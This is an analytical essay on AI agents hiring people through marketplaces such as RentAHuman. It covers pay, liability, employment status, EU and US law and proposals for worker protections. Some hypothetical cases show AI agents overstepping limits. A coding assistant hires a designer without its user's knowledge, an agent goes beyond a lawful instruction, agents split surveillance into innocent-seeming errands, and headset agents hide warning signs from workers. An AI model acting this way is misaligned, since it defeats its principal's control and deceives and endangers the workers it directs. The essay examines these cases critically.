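Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, interviewed 37 managers at food and grocery delivery platforms to ask whether workers strengthen these systems by resisting them. Uber's changes in California look like an example. Drivers used their new freedom to refuse rides, and Uber saw the refusals in its data and wrote a rule against refusing too often. Larry's footage won him one fare but didn't change the rules. Drivers can outwit the software only until the platform changes it, and the platform can see every driver's behaviour, while each driver sees only their own.

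### When the requesters are AI agents

Uber sets drivers' pay, assigns their jobs, keeps their ratings and can close their accounts. On a marketplace like RentAHuman, many separate agents post tasks, and an agent that a worker turns down can't stop the next one from hiring them, so refusing a task should be less risky than it is for an Uber driver. The advantage may be small, though, because Mechanical Turk had thousands of requesters and workers' pay still seems to have been easy to hold down. Agents may also compete less than their number suggests. If many of them run on the same few AI models and consult the same past listings, they could arrive at similar prices without any agreement.

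The platform still holds the reviews, the escrow and the accounts, and all the agents depend on it. If it ranked workers by how often they accept bookings, refusing one agent would lower a worker's standing with every other agent on the site, including those that would not have penalized the refusal. A worker with two years of good reviews would find it hard to leave, because their profile on a rival marketplace would be blank. Acceptance rates, ratings and unexplained removal could therefore affect workers on an agent marketplace much as they do on Uber, whoever the requesters are.

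Short time limits have less justification when an AI agent is hiring. Uber can justify them because a passenger is waiting, but an agent that needs photographs of a shop by Friday loses nothing by letting people decide overnight, so any ten-minute deadline is one that a person or the agent chose to set. Workers may still hurry if the agent accepts the first adequate applicant. The missing information also differs. Workers on an open listing usually see the price in advance, which Uber's drivers once didn't, but they may not see the task's purpose.

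Agents could vary pay more than Uber does, because they can negotiate with each person in private. Suppose an agent has two envelopes to deliver, each worth $60 to its principal. Ruth will accept $22 and Owen $8. If the agent posts a single public price, the best choice is $22, which hires both and gains the principal $76. A price of $8 would hire only Owen and gain $52. If the agent privately offered each worker their minimum, the principal would gain $90. The extra $14 comes entirely from Owen's pay. The agent would have to guess his minimum, but a worker who cuts the hourly rate on their profile, as the WIRED reporter did, gives it a fairly good hint.

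## What law and scenario studies say about who directs and answers for a task

If Owen delivers the envelope and no money arrives, he can't sue the agent that hired him. No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, as JURIST points out, so it can't be a party to a contract. His contract must be with the developer who built the agent, the company or person whose account it used, or the platform. RentAHuman says agents "hire" and "manage" people, but that wording doesn't show which of the three it is.

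### Who owes the money

Software has been making contracts for its owners for decades. Someone who buys a kettle from an online shop has a contract with the company, even though no employee saw the order. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows a program to form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did. Common-law courts also generally ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the parties' words and conduct, so a principal can't avoid an obligation by saying they never thought about the envelope. Under this approach, the principal owes Owen $25, and the platform owes him whatever it promised about escrow in its terms. The developer of the AI model probably owes him nothing.

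The coding assistant that hires a logo designer overnight is a harder case. Its user supplied the payment card but may not have known that it could hire anyone. When a human representative exceeds their instructions, the law often protects an outsider who reasonably relied on the representative's apparent authority. The law is less settled on how far that protection extends to software, though the designer would have a good argument because the user connected the card.

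The wording of a listing can also affect whether the requester has to pay. A person who advertises a reward for a lost dog usually has to pay whoever answers the advertisement by returning the dog. A listing that promises $10 to anyone who uploads a photograph of a particular bus stop might create the same duty. But if the listing lets the requester choose among the photographs, a worker may have no contract until the requester picks theirs, and so no claim if the requester disappears before then.

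A worker with a good claim may still struggle to find someone to bring it against, because an agent can register on RentAHuman with only a name and an email address. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $25. In practice, a worker has the best chance of being paid if the money is already in escrow and a platform administrator is willing to release it.

Giving agents legal personality wouldn't necessarily help. JURIST describes a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its staff with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until no humans are left. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this. A worker hired by such a company would have a contract with a legal person, but no human to explain the job or reconsider a refusal to pay.

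### Whether the worker is an employee

Mixon (2026), in *AI is hiring*, asks who the employer is when an AI agent sends someone to photograph equipment in a warehouse and the worker breaks an ankle. A $25 contract doesn't settle what happens then. Employees typically have a minimum wage, sick pay and insurance against such accidents, while independent contractors mostly have to provide their own protection.

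Courts often decide who is an employee by asking who controls the work in practice. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage. JURIST attributes the ruling largely to Uber's tight control over routes, fares and access to the app. The court also declined to start from Uber's written terms, because employment law exists partly to protect people who have little say over them.

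Other courts have since disagreed. According to JURIST, France's top court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber had changed its app, and in January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion to the British court about similar drivers. Differences in national law may explain part of the disagreement, but the French reversal suggests that a company can change its workers' legal status by changing its software. Such a change can be legitimate, because drivers who can refuse more trips and judge them better do control more of their work, and a test based on control should then produce a different result.

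JURIST argues that AI agents strengthen the case for treating workers as employees, because the more exactly software specifies a job, the less room the worker has for judgement. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek (2022), in *De-gigging the labour market*, argue similarly that the more any platform automates monitoring and decisions, the more likely the worker is to be its subordinate. They also describe a vicious circle, in which people without employee status lack the collective rights that would help them challenge the software.

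Detailed instructions alone don't make an employer. A couple who order a wedding cake may specify every sugar flower without employing the baker, because they care about the result and the baker decides how to produce it. An agent that asks for four photographs of a shop is in much the same position. An agent that also demands continuous video and a live location, and corrects the worker during the task, controls how the work is done.

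Agent-posted errands are also less likely to count as employment because they are short and a worker may never deal with the same requester again. In addition, control is divided between the requester and the platform, whereas Uber holds all of it. A court could find that the worker's restrictions together amount to a great deal of control, but that neither the requester nor the platform exercises enough of it to be the employer. This problem doesn't arise in Andon Labs' shop, because a company formally employs the people its agent manages.

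### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is meant to make employment status easier to establish. The law presumes an employment relationship only after someone shows facts indicating that a platform directs and controls a person's work, and national law largely determines which facts count. Workers, their representatives or national authorities can invoke the presumption, as the European Parliament explains, and the platform then has to prove that the relationship is something else.

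Other parts of the Directive regulate the software. They cover genuinely self-employed people too, which matters here because many people who run errands for agents will be self-employed. The main rules are:

- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them.
- People must oversee those systems, and only a human being can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.
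- Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions. If software takes or supports a decision not to pay for completed work, the platform must give its reasons in writing.
- Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, give some evidence that human review is worth having. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Such a survey can't give a reliable error rate for automated suspensions, but it suggests that mistakes are not rare.

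Member states had to put the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and only four of the 27 did so on time. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Eurofound (2026) reports that Germany had published no draft by late September, when its upper house asked the government for a bill. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

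A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, so most workers in the other 23 countries still have to rely on older rules, which can have some force. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

It is unclear whether the Directive covers a marketplace where outside agents do the hiring. The Directive defines a digital labour platform by four features: the service runs at least partly online, a customer requests it, organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of it, and it uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. RentAHuman seems to have the first three, since it handles bookings, escrow, reviews and disputes as well as displaying listings.

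The Directive puts its duties concerning automated systems on the platform. RentAHuman releases some payments automatically, and any software it uses to rank or remove workers would presumably count as such a system. But the program that turns down an applicant or rejects a photograph usually belongs to the customer. A court might decide that a platform uses these agents when it builds its service around them. It might also treat each agent as the customer's own tool, in which case Owen could demand written reasons if the platform's software withheld his $25 but not if the customer's agent did. The presumption of employment has the same weakness, because it concerns the relationship between worker and platform, while the customer gives most of the instructions.

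The Directive's rule on intermediaries helps only a little. Member states must give people who work through an intermediary the same protection as those who contract directly with a platform, as Fisher Phillips notes. A firm that took in clients' errands and used agents to staff them might qualify as an intermediary or even a platform, but David, who was waiting outside Soho House for his Pepsi, would not qualify as either.

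The EU's AI Act may fill part of the gap. FEPS explains that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. An agent choosing among 29 applicants does roughly that. It is unclear whether choosing someone for a half-hour errand counts as recruitment, and the EU has postponed the duties for these uses until December 2027.

### Human-in-the-loop bills in the United States

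American lawmakers have mostly approached the problem one industry at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, reviews state and federal bills that call for a "human in the loop" and finds that their requirements for that person differ greatly.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Simple review | Virginia's 2025 law on criminal-justice decisions | Some human involvement in the decision |
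| Worker in command | California's SB 1011, on critical infrastructure | Workers have "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model |
| Independent evaluation | California's SB 947, on hiring, firing and promotion | A reviewer gathers separate evidence about the worker |
| Reserved tasks | Illinois's SB 3702, on nursing | Humans carry out named tasks, such as nursing assessments |

The last three were bills in the 2026 session. Simple review is the weakest kind of rule, since a glance may satisfy it. Some bills excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the output, and Khan says this can let a business avoid disclosure with only a cursory look. An earlier version of SB 1011 would have stopped companies from using performance targets that push workers into accepting the model's recommendation, because workers can't freely use a right to override if they would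 lose their jobs for it.

None of Khan's examples involves a worker hired by a customer's AI agent. SB 947 comes closest because it covers hiring decisions, but it applies to employers, and people often dispute whether such a worker has one. California's AB 2575, a bill to protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, deals directly with the moral crumple zone. A similar rule for hired errands would help workers who followed misleading instructions in good faith, though it would need an exception for those who knew what they were really doing.

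Krook doubts that requiring a human in the loop can work for agents, because reviewing every step would make them very slow and it is hard to tell in advance which steps are critical. Even sending an email could be critical if it contains company secrets. This is a fair objection to reviewing everything, but hiring is easier to single out than most steps because it involves a payment and a stranger.

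### Tasks split so that no worker sees the purpose

A reviewer who saw one listing at a time could still miss its purpose. JURIST describes a hypothetical user who wants to know another person's daily routine. The agent divides this goal into small observations and assigns each to a different worker. No worker has to follow the person, and only the agent and its user see the combined results.

People have always been able to divide work like this, often for good reasons. A company planning a product launch may send parts of a brochure to different printers so that none of them can leak it. JURIST argues that an agent can produce hundreds of such errands, for hundreds of strangers, in the time a person takes to write an email. That makes concealment easy for someone who wants it. An agent could also conceal the purpose by accident, if it divides work for efficiency and leaves the purpose out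 because no single errand needs it.

Splitting a task limits the worker's knowledge more than a vague listing does. A worker can ask for details missing from a vague listing, but in a split task they may know every detail of their own errand and still not know what it is for, because the harm lies in the combination. They control their action as "photographing a building" but not as "helping somebody find a target". The platform might be able to see the connection if all the errands came from one account, but a user could hide it by using several accounts or marketplaces.

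Criminal law has long treated people who help to commit a crime without knowing it as "innocent agents", and holds the person who used them responsible as though that person had carried out the act. In a sixteenth-century English case that Krook cites, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child, but his wife was not.

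A worker who knows more can be guilty, even though nobody can prosecute the AI agent that gave the instructions. To be an accomplice in English law, a person must know at least the essential facts that make the act a crime, though deliberately avoiding those facts may be enough. A worker who answered the listing for a stand-in at job interviews would therefore find it hard to plead ignorance, while the library caller would have a much better defence.

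Innocent agency passes responsibility up to whoever planned the crime, which works well if that was the agent's user. It works badly if the user asked for something lawful and the agent invented the criminal part, because the agent has no guilty mind in law and the user had no guilty intention. Krook considers five scenarios and asks in each whether the four parties would be liable:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
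|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user wants the crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users act together | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents instruct other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

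By Krook's count, someone is clearly liable in one of these 20 outcomes, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine leave a party without liability. The count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the 20 outcomes belong to the AI agent, which can't be liable under current law, and another party may still be liable for the same crime. When the user wants the crime, for example, the user can go to prison. The more serious gaps are in the first and third scenarios, where there may be no one to hold responsible if the worker doesn't know about the crime.

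In another respect, Krook probably understates the gap. He writes that a user who planned one crime can be liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so prosecutors would find it harder to convict a user whose agent went further than planned.

In every scenario, the worker is the only party whose liability depends on what they knew. If the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only human the police can find. Krook warns that the police would then have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. This gives the worker a reason to keep the listing and every message.

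Krook suggests that workers may eventually have a duty to take reasonable care when an AI agent instructs them, and proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge. A duty of care seems reasonable for obvious cases, such as a request to receive a large sum and pass it on. Strict liability is harder to defend for workers. Split tasks are dangerous because a careful worker can't detect them, so punishing that worker would deter people from taking errands without helping them choose better ones. The argument is stronger for users, who know the original goal and can limit what the agent may do. Krook compares users to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who must pay for the damage if it escapes.

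### Instructions in a headset

An agent could divide work even more finely if it could see what the worker sees. *The Shadow Boss* (Lee, 2026) considers agents that direct people through smart glasses or other headsets. The "Shadow Boss" displays one movement at a time, perhaps with an arrow on the pavement or a highlight around a valve, rather than assigning a whole task such as delivering a package.

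Lee built eight scenarios from RentAHuman's documentation and early tasks, workers' posts and interviews, and earlier research on gig work and headsets. He listed what headsets can do, such as tracking a wearer's gaze or mapping a room, and asked how an agent might hire, direct or evaluate someone by exploiting each ability. He then wrote short stories, merged those that were too similar, and grouped the results by how much the headset hid and how finely it divided the work.

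In one story, a handyman accepts $200 to inspect a breaker box in a foreclosed house. His glasses dim the "No Trespassing" signs and display an "Authorized Inspection" badge on the door frame. The police arrive as he leaves, and the AI agent disconnects. In another, a chemical plant's software pays someone $2,000 to spend ten minutes turning a valve. The worker's glasses hide the hazard signs and flashing alarms, and the worker falls seriously ill years later.

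Both stories rely on "diminished reality", which means removing or blurring real objects in the wearer's view. This threatens a worker's control more directly than a vague listing does. A worker misled by a listing can still notice a warning sign on arrival and turn back, but not if the glasses have erased the sign. The worker would also struggle to prove the erasure afterwards, because investigators would find the sign on the wall and a log showing that the worker turned the valve.

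Other scenarios concern slower harm. In one, a warehouse worker who has followed arrows on a display for years can no longer find bread in a supermarket when the display fails. Lee supports this with research linking heavy reliance on satellite navigation to weaker spatial skills. The comparison is suggestive, but Lee presents the loss of skill as a hypothesis, and nobody has studied workers over several years as they take instructions from agents through headsets.

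A scenario can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The handyman's story shows that a log of instructions is incomplete evidence unless it also records what the glasses displayed. All eight of Lee's scenarios end in harm, but they cannot be used to estimate how often such harm happens, because he was looking for harmful uses. He finished the paper within two weeks of RentAHuman's launch, when there was little experience to draw on, and he assumes that headsets locate people perfectly and that agents are highly competent. He acknowledges that real devices lose track of their position and run out of battery, that the law may change, and that workers often find ways round the software that manages them. Wearing a headset was not among the kinds of requirement in the May audit of listings.

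## Proposals for giving workers more control, and how far they have been tested

Lee's handyman needed glasses that couldn't hide a warning sign during the job, but most proposals for protecting workers start earlier, with what a listing reveals before anyone accepts it. Older platforms already use some of these ideas, but researchers have tested few of them, and none in a trial on a marketplace where AI agents hire people.

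### Telling workers what they are agreeing to

Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label requesters accurately and to show whether each listing came through the website, the API or MCP. RentAHuman could probably do this easily, because its server appears to give each account an identifier that depends on how the account logs in. For now, the site relies on what users say about themselves. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), co-founder Alexander Liteplo says that most listings come from people who run or use agents, and that the site can distinguish the two because users "identify themselves". YeckehZaare warns in the same article that no one can verify the labels from the public data.

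People can mistake a human's request for an AI's, as well as the reverse. The Hungarian artist Peter Weiler used the site to pay someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job." The idea and the money were Weiler's, so the sign was at most partly true. A label showing the channel used to post the job wouldn't have settled who was behind it. Workers would benefit more from knowing who the principal is and which decisions the agent makes alone. Some requesters would resist disclosing this because it may put off applicants, as the agent running Andon Labs' shop predicted, and because people seem to do lower-quality work when they know an AI will judge it.

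A statement of purpose would tell workers what the task is for. One listing offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. Writing a sentence of explanation takes little effort, but some requesters have good reasons for secrecy, such as an unannounced product. Requesters can also lie, or give a purpose that is accurate for one errand but misleading about the larger task. In JURIST's example of surveillance split into errands, one worker notes which car is parked outside an address at night, which a requester could plausibly describe as a "parking survey". Even a false statement would help that worker show later that they had acted in good faith.

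YeckehZaare's thirteen proof requirements could also serve as a checklist on every listing. A worker would then see, for example, that an otherwise remote job includes a trip to photograph the result. Filling in the checklist might take a requester a minute, but keeping it accurate is harder. YeckehZaare's keyword rules missed most requests for identity proof, and even with two human coders, a third person had to decide 873 of the 981 records. A platform could avoid most of that work by making the checklist binding, so that a requester couldn't reject a job for lacking proof that the checklist left out. YeckehZaare has not yet validated the checklist with workers.

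*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest research on what workers want from disclosure, but it concerns a different danger, exposure to disturbing material in online tasks such as moderating violent content or trying to provoke an AI model into harmful output. The researchers held hour-long design sessions with 11 workers, 3 platform representatives and 15 people who create such tasks. They met each participant separately, partly so that workers could speak freely. Workers in the workshops on AI manager clones may not have felt able to do so.

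Participants described a task they knew, sketched an ideal way to disclose its risks, and then criticised mock-ups. Some mock-ups gave workers no way to opt out, some offered a single choice about "sensitive tasks", and others let workers filter particular topics such as cyberbullying. Task creators saw tools that used AI to suggest warnings or keywords for them.

Workers wanted clear, specific warnings so they could make an informed decision. Task creators might fear that detail would deter people from taking part. Platforms wanted to protect workers, but also to avoid intervening and to keep participation high. The task creators' fear is a fairly good argument for disclosure, because a warning that deters workers contains information that matters to their decision. But the sessions only collected opinions about designs, and didn't measure whether a warning changes which tasks people accept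 or whether those who accept come to less harm.

Qian and colleagues recommend both filters that adapt to the worker and AI tools that help write warnings. For errands, a filter might exclude any job that involves filming other people or posting from a personal account. Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants, already lets researchers mark a study as sensitive and lets workers report tasks, though it is unclear how well either feature works.

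### Screening out harmful listings

A platform can also remove bad listings before workers see them. Mehta and Deshkumar tried this on their February sample with seven simple rules, mostly keyword searches.

| What the rule looks for | Listings flagged | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 | 0 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 0 |
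| Getting round login checks | 1 | 0 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 1 |
| Paid social-media follows | 5 | 0 |
| At least one rule | 52 | 1 |

The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, only one of them wrongly, and caught every listing that the coders had marked as a security concern. This near-perfect result is unsurprising because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the listings and tested them on the same listings. The coders counted two borderline listings as abuse only after the rules had flagged them and the coders had looked again. The count of wrong flags also leaves out obvious test posts and spam. A fair test would apply the same rules to listings from a later month.

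Most of the flags come from one rule, which flags listings that offer many places at low pay. It would also flag an honest survey that paid 500 people a dollar each. Dishonest requesters could avoid this rule by splitting a large listing into several small ones, and the keyword rules by rewording their listings, as Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge.

Even perfect screening would not give workers control, because the platform would be deciding which jobs are acceptable. That is reasonable for account fraud, but it does not change the listings that pass. The Porto listing broke no obvious rule, and a worker who took it wouldn't have known why they were walking in circles. An honest listing can also pay badly, demand a video and give the requester unlimited discretion over payment.

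### Refusing, and being able to afford to

A worker who learns something worrying from a listing needs to be able to turn the job down safely. A marketplace could leave refusals out of its rankings and keep direct bookings pending until the worker agrees. On RentAHuman, direct bookings start as "confirmed". Requesters would wait a little longer for an answer. The refusals by Uber's California drivers suggest that the inconvenience can be greater, but few errands are as urgent as a ride.

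This protection could fail without workers noticing, because they can't see how a platform ranks them. The platform would therefore have to publish what affects rankings and let outsiders check. Persistent messages also put pressure on workers. RentAHuman's guide limits notification emails to one every four hours per person and lets people unsubscribe. That might have reduced the number of reminders the WIRED reporter received about the flowers, although it doesn't limit the messages themselves.

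Workers lose the most by refusing after they have started a task. In the shop photograph case, a worker who respects the owner's objection loses $12. A marketplace could require requesters to pay a smaller fee to anyone who turns up but stops for a stated reason. Suppose an errand pays $25, the fee for stopping is $10, and one worker in ten stops. The fee then adds an average of $1 to the cost of each hire. If half of them stopped, it would add $5, and the requester would suspect that people were collecting fees without trying. Location data could show that a worker had made the trip, but collecting it would mean more monitoring.

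Such a fee would help answer the objection that disclosure does nothing for people who can't afford to say no. Suppose Owen's listing stated that an AI agent was hiring, named the law firm behind it, explained the envelope and warned that he must film a receptionist. He would still accept because he needs money for dinner, and Olsaretti would still call his choice non-voluntary. Other people's refusals wouldn't help him much either. If 20 of 29 applicants withdrew over the video, the requester would have nine left and no reason to stop requiring it.

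Disclosure might even leave Owen worse off, because a worker's legal liability often depends on what the worker knew. If he couldn't afford to heed a warning, its main effect might be to let the platform show, after something went wrong, that he had read it.

The objection is right about whether Owen works today, but not about which job he takes. If another agent offers him $25 to water plants, full information lets him choose the errand that doesn't involve filming a stranger. He also needs information to invoke a fee for stopping, because he must first know that the task has changed or that its stated purpose was false. Disclosure is therefore worth having for poor workers, as long as it doesn't replace rules about pay.

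### A say over the method

The simplest way to give workers more control over how they do a task is to specify the result and leave the method open. A listing could ask for confirmation that an envelope arrived and accept a stamped receipt, a reply from the office or a video. This would be less convenient for the requester, since software can check one kind of proof more easily than three. The listing would also have to commit the requester to accepting any of the options, because workers would have no real choice if the agent kept rejecting receipts.

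A right to pause would let a worker suspend a task's time limit while somebody resolves a problem. The photographer outside the shop could report the owner's objection and keep the booking while waiting for an answer. RentAHuman's guide describes bookings that go from confirmed to in progress to completed, and it does not mention a pause. Pausing would delay tasks, and a worker might do it to gain time for another job. Limiting the length of a pause would prevent most of the delay and misuse.

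Workers also need a person who can answer them, because an agent that replies within seconds may lack the authority to change the task or may misjudge the situation. Mehta and Deshkumar propose that a person approve any listing whose price, category or number of places makes it risky, and that MCP software block high-risk hiring without such approval. They tested neither idea. Both would strengthen the principal's control over the agent, but the worker would still have no one to call unless the marketplace required a named contact who can change the job and release payment. RentAHuman already lets an agent pair with a human operator, so it could require pairing for errands that send someone to a physical place. Small requesters would have to keep a person available, and some would name a contact who never replies. If workers were entitled to the stopping fee whenever a question went unanswered,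 requesters would have a reason to reply.

*Human Tool* (2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent leads the work and treats each person as a tool it can call through an interface modelled on MCP. The interface records what the person can do, what information they have access to and the conditions for calling on them. The agent divides its goal into steps. When a step meets those conditions, the agent sends the person a structured request, receives the response and updates its record of the task. People contribute when called and don't supervise the work continuously.

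This looks like a specification for Bhatt's clinician working as a thermometer. But the precision could also protect workers. If an interface defines a task's exact inputs and outputs, an agent that adds an hour's waiting to a delivery has visibly departed from the definition. A designer could also include "declined" and "paused, with a reason" among the valid responses and require the agent to deal with them. The protection would depend largely on who writes the conditions for calling on a worker. Owen could use the interface to filter requests if he could specify that no agent may ask him to film people, but if the agent's developer wrote all the conditions, the interface would only give him instructions.

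### Setting the price and getting paid

Counter-offers would let workers help set the price. RentAHuman's messaging tool already allows them, but nothing obliges an agent to consider one. A marketplace could require every listing to accept bids and every agent to answer them, which would take software little effort. The results might disappoint workers, as when most Uber riders in California turned down drivers who charged more. Bids also reveal how little somebody will accept, and with 29 applicants they may well push the price down. Banning offers below the posted price would prevent that, though agents could respond by posting lower prices.

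A minimum rate doesn't depend on workers' bargaining skill, because the platform would refuse any listing that paid less than a set amount per hour. Where requesters have power over pay, a modest floor needn't destroy jobs. A principal who values a delivery at $60 and pays $20 for it would still gain $35 if the floor raised the price to $25. The minimum rate is perhaps the best tested of the proposals about price. John Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2025) analysed an experiment in which an online labour market randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to job openings. Firms facing a minimum paid higher hourly wages, made slightly fewer hires, bought substantially fewer hours and turned to more productive workers. So the floor helped those who got the jobs more than it helped the least experienced applicants.

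Fixed-price errands are harder to cover. The requester estimates the hours, so a $10 job that takes an hour can appear to pay $20 an hour if the listing says thirty minutes. A platform would have to compare estimates with the time workers actually spend.

Some requesters get unpaid work from applicants before hiring anyone. One remedy is a rule that they pay for any trial work an application requires. For a $25 listing with 29 applicants, paying even $1 each would cost $29, more than the job itself. This cost is meant to push requesters to shortlist two or three people before asking for samples. The fee might also attract people with no interest in the job.

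Mehta and Deshkumar also propose an escrow lock, which would stop a requester from closing a listing after people have applied unless it pays or formally rejects them. This could affect many listings, since 404 of the 779 in the May sample had the status "cancelled", though YeckehZaare treats these only as advertisements.

Mechanical Turk ran a version of this rule for years. Requesters had 30 days to approve or reject finished work, after which the site approved it automatically, according to *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026), the notice of the site's closure on 30 September. Workers were therefore paid even if the requester stopped responding, and the rule also covered work still awaiting review when the site shut down. RentAHuman's guide promises payment in such cases only for direct commissions. The Russian marketplace in Glama's directory holds the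 money in escrow until the requester approves the work.

Automatic payment protects workers when a requester doesn't respond, but not when an agent rejects work unfairly, which it can do in bulk at no cost. A rejection should therefore cite a requirement in the listing. An example in RentAHuman's guide comes close to this. The requester sets criteria for product photographs in advance, including a minimum size and a white background, and later opens a dispute because the pictures are too small and the backgrounds distracting. An administrator then decides. The guide is written for agents and explains only how requesters open disputes. Workers need the right to open them too, and a requester who repeatedly loses disputes should pay something for the delay.

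Agent marketplaces could also copy how freelance sites for human clients handle rejected or unfinished work. According to PeoplePerHour's *Money Protection Guarantee*, a buyer who rejects an invoice can tell the freelancer what remains to be done, and a freelancer may be entitled to part of the money if the buyer cancels a job in progress. The word "may" gives the platform a good deal of discretion, but part-payment would matter to Owen, who otherwise gets $25 or nothing.

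### Workers rating the requesters

All these rules depend on platforms agreeing to adopt them. In 2008 the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon, a browser extension for Mechanical Turk workers that didn't need Amazon's agreement. It displayed workers' reviews of requesters next to the requesters' tasks. Reviewers scored how well a requester communicated, how generously and promptly it paid, and how fairly it approved or rejected work. This gave workers some information about requesters, who already got information about workers' records from Amazon.

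Reviews of requesters seem to have affected workers' pay. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) found that workers earned about 40% more per hour from requesters with good reviews, because the tasks took less time and the requesters rejected less work. Requesters with good reputations could also recruit workers faster, which gave them a reason to behave well. Reviews help least when work is scarce, since workers with no other offers may have to accept a job from a one-star requester.

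Agents would be harder to rate than Mechanical Turk's requesters. According to RentAHuman's guide, an agent can look up a worker's reviews before hiring, and can also create new identities, switch between them and permanently delete old ones. An agent with a bad reputation could therefore start again under a new identity. Reviews would have to be tied to the person or company that pays, which again requires disclosing the principal. Unpaid reviewers would also have to keep up with software that posts listings in rapid bursts.

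Workers who want to leave a badly run marketplace also need another one that offers work. In August 2026, YeckehZaare rechecked RentAHuman's smaller rivals and found no open listings on Human Pages and four on GoHireHumans.
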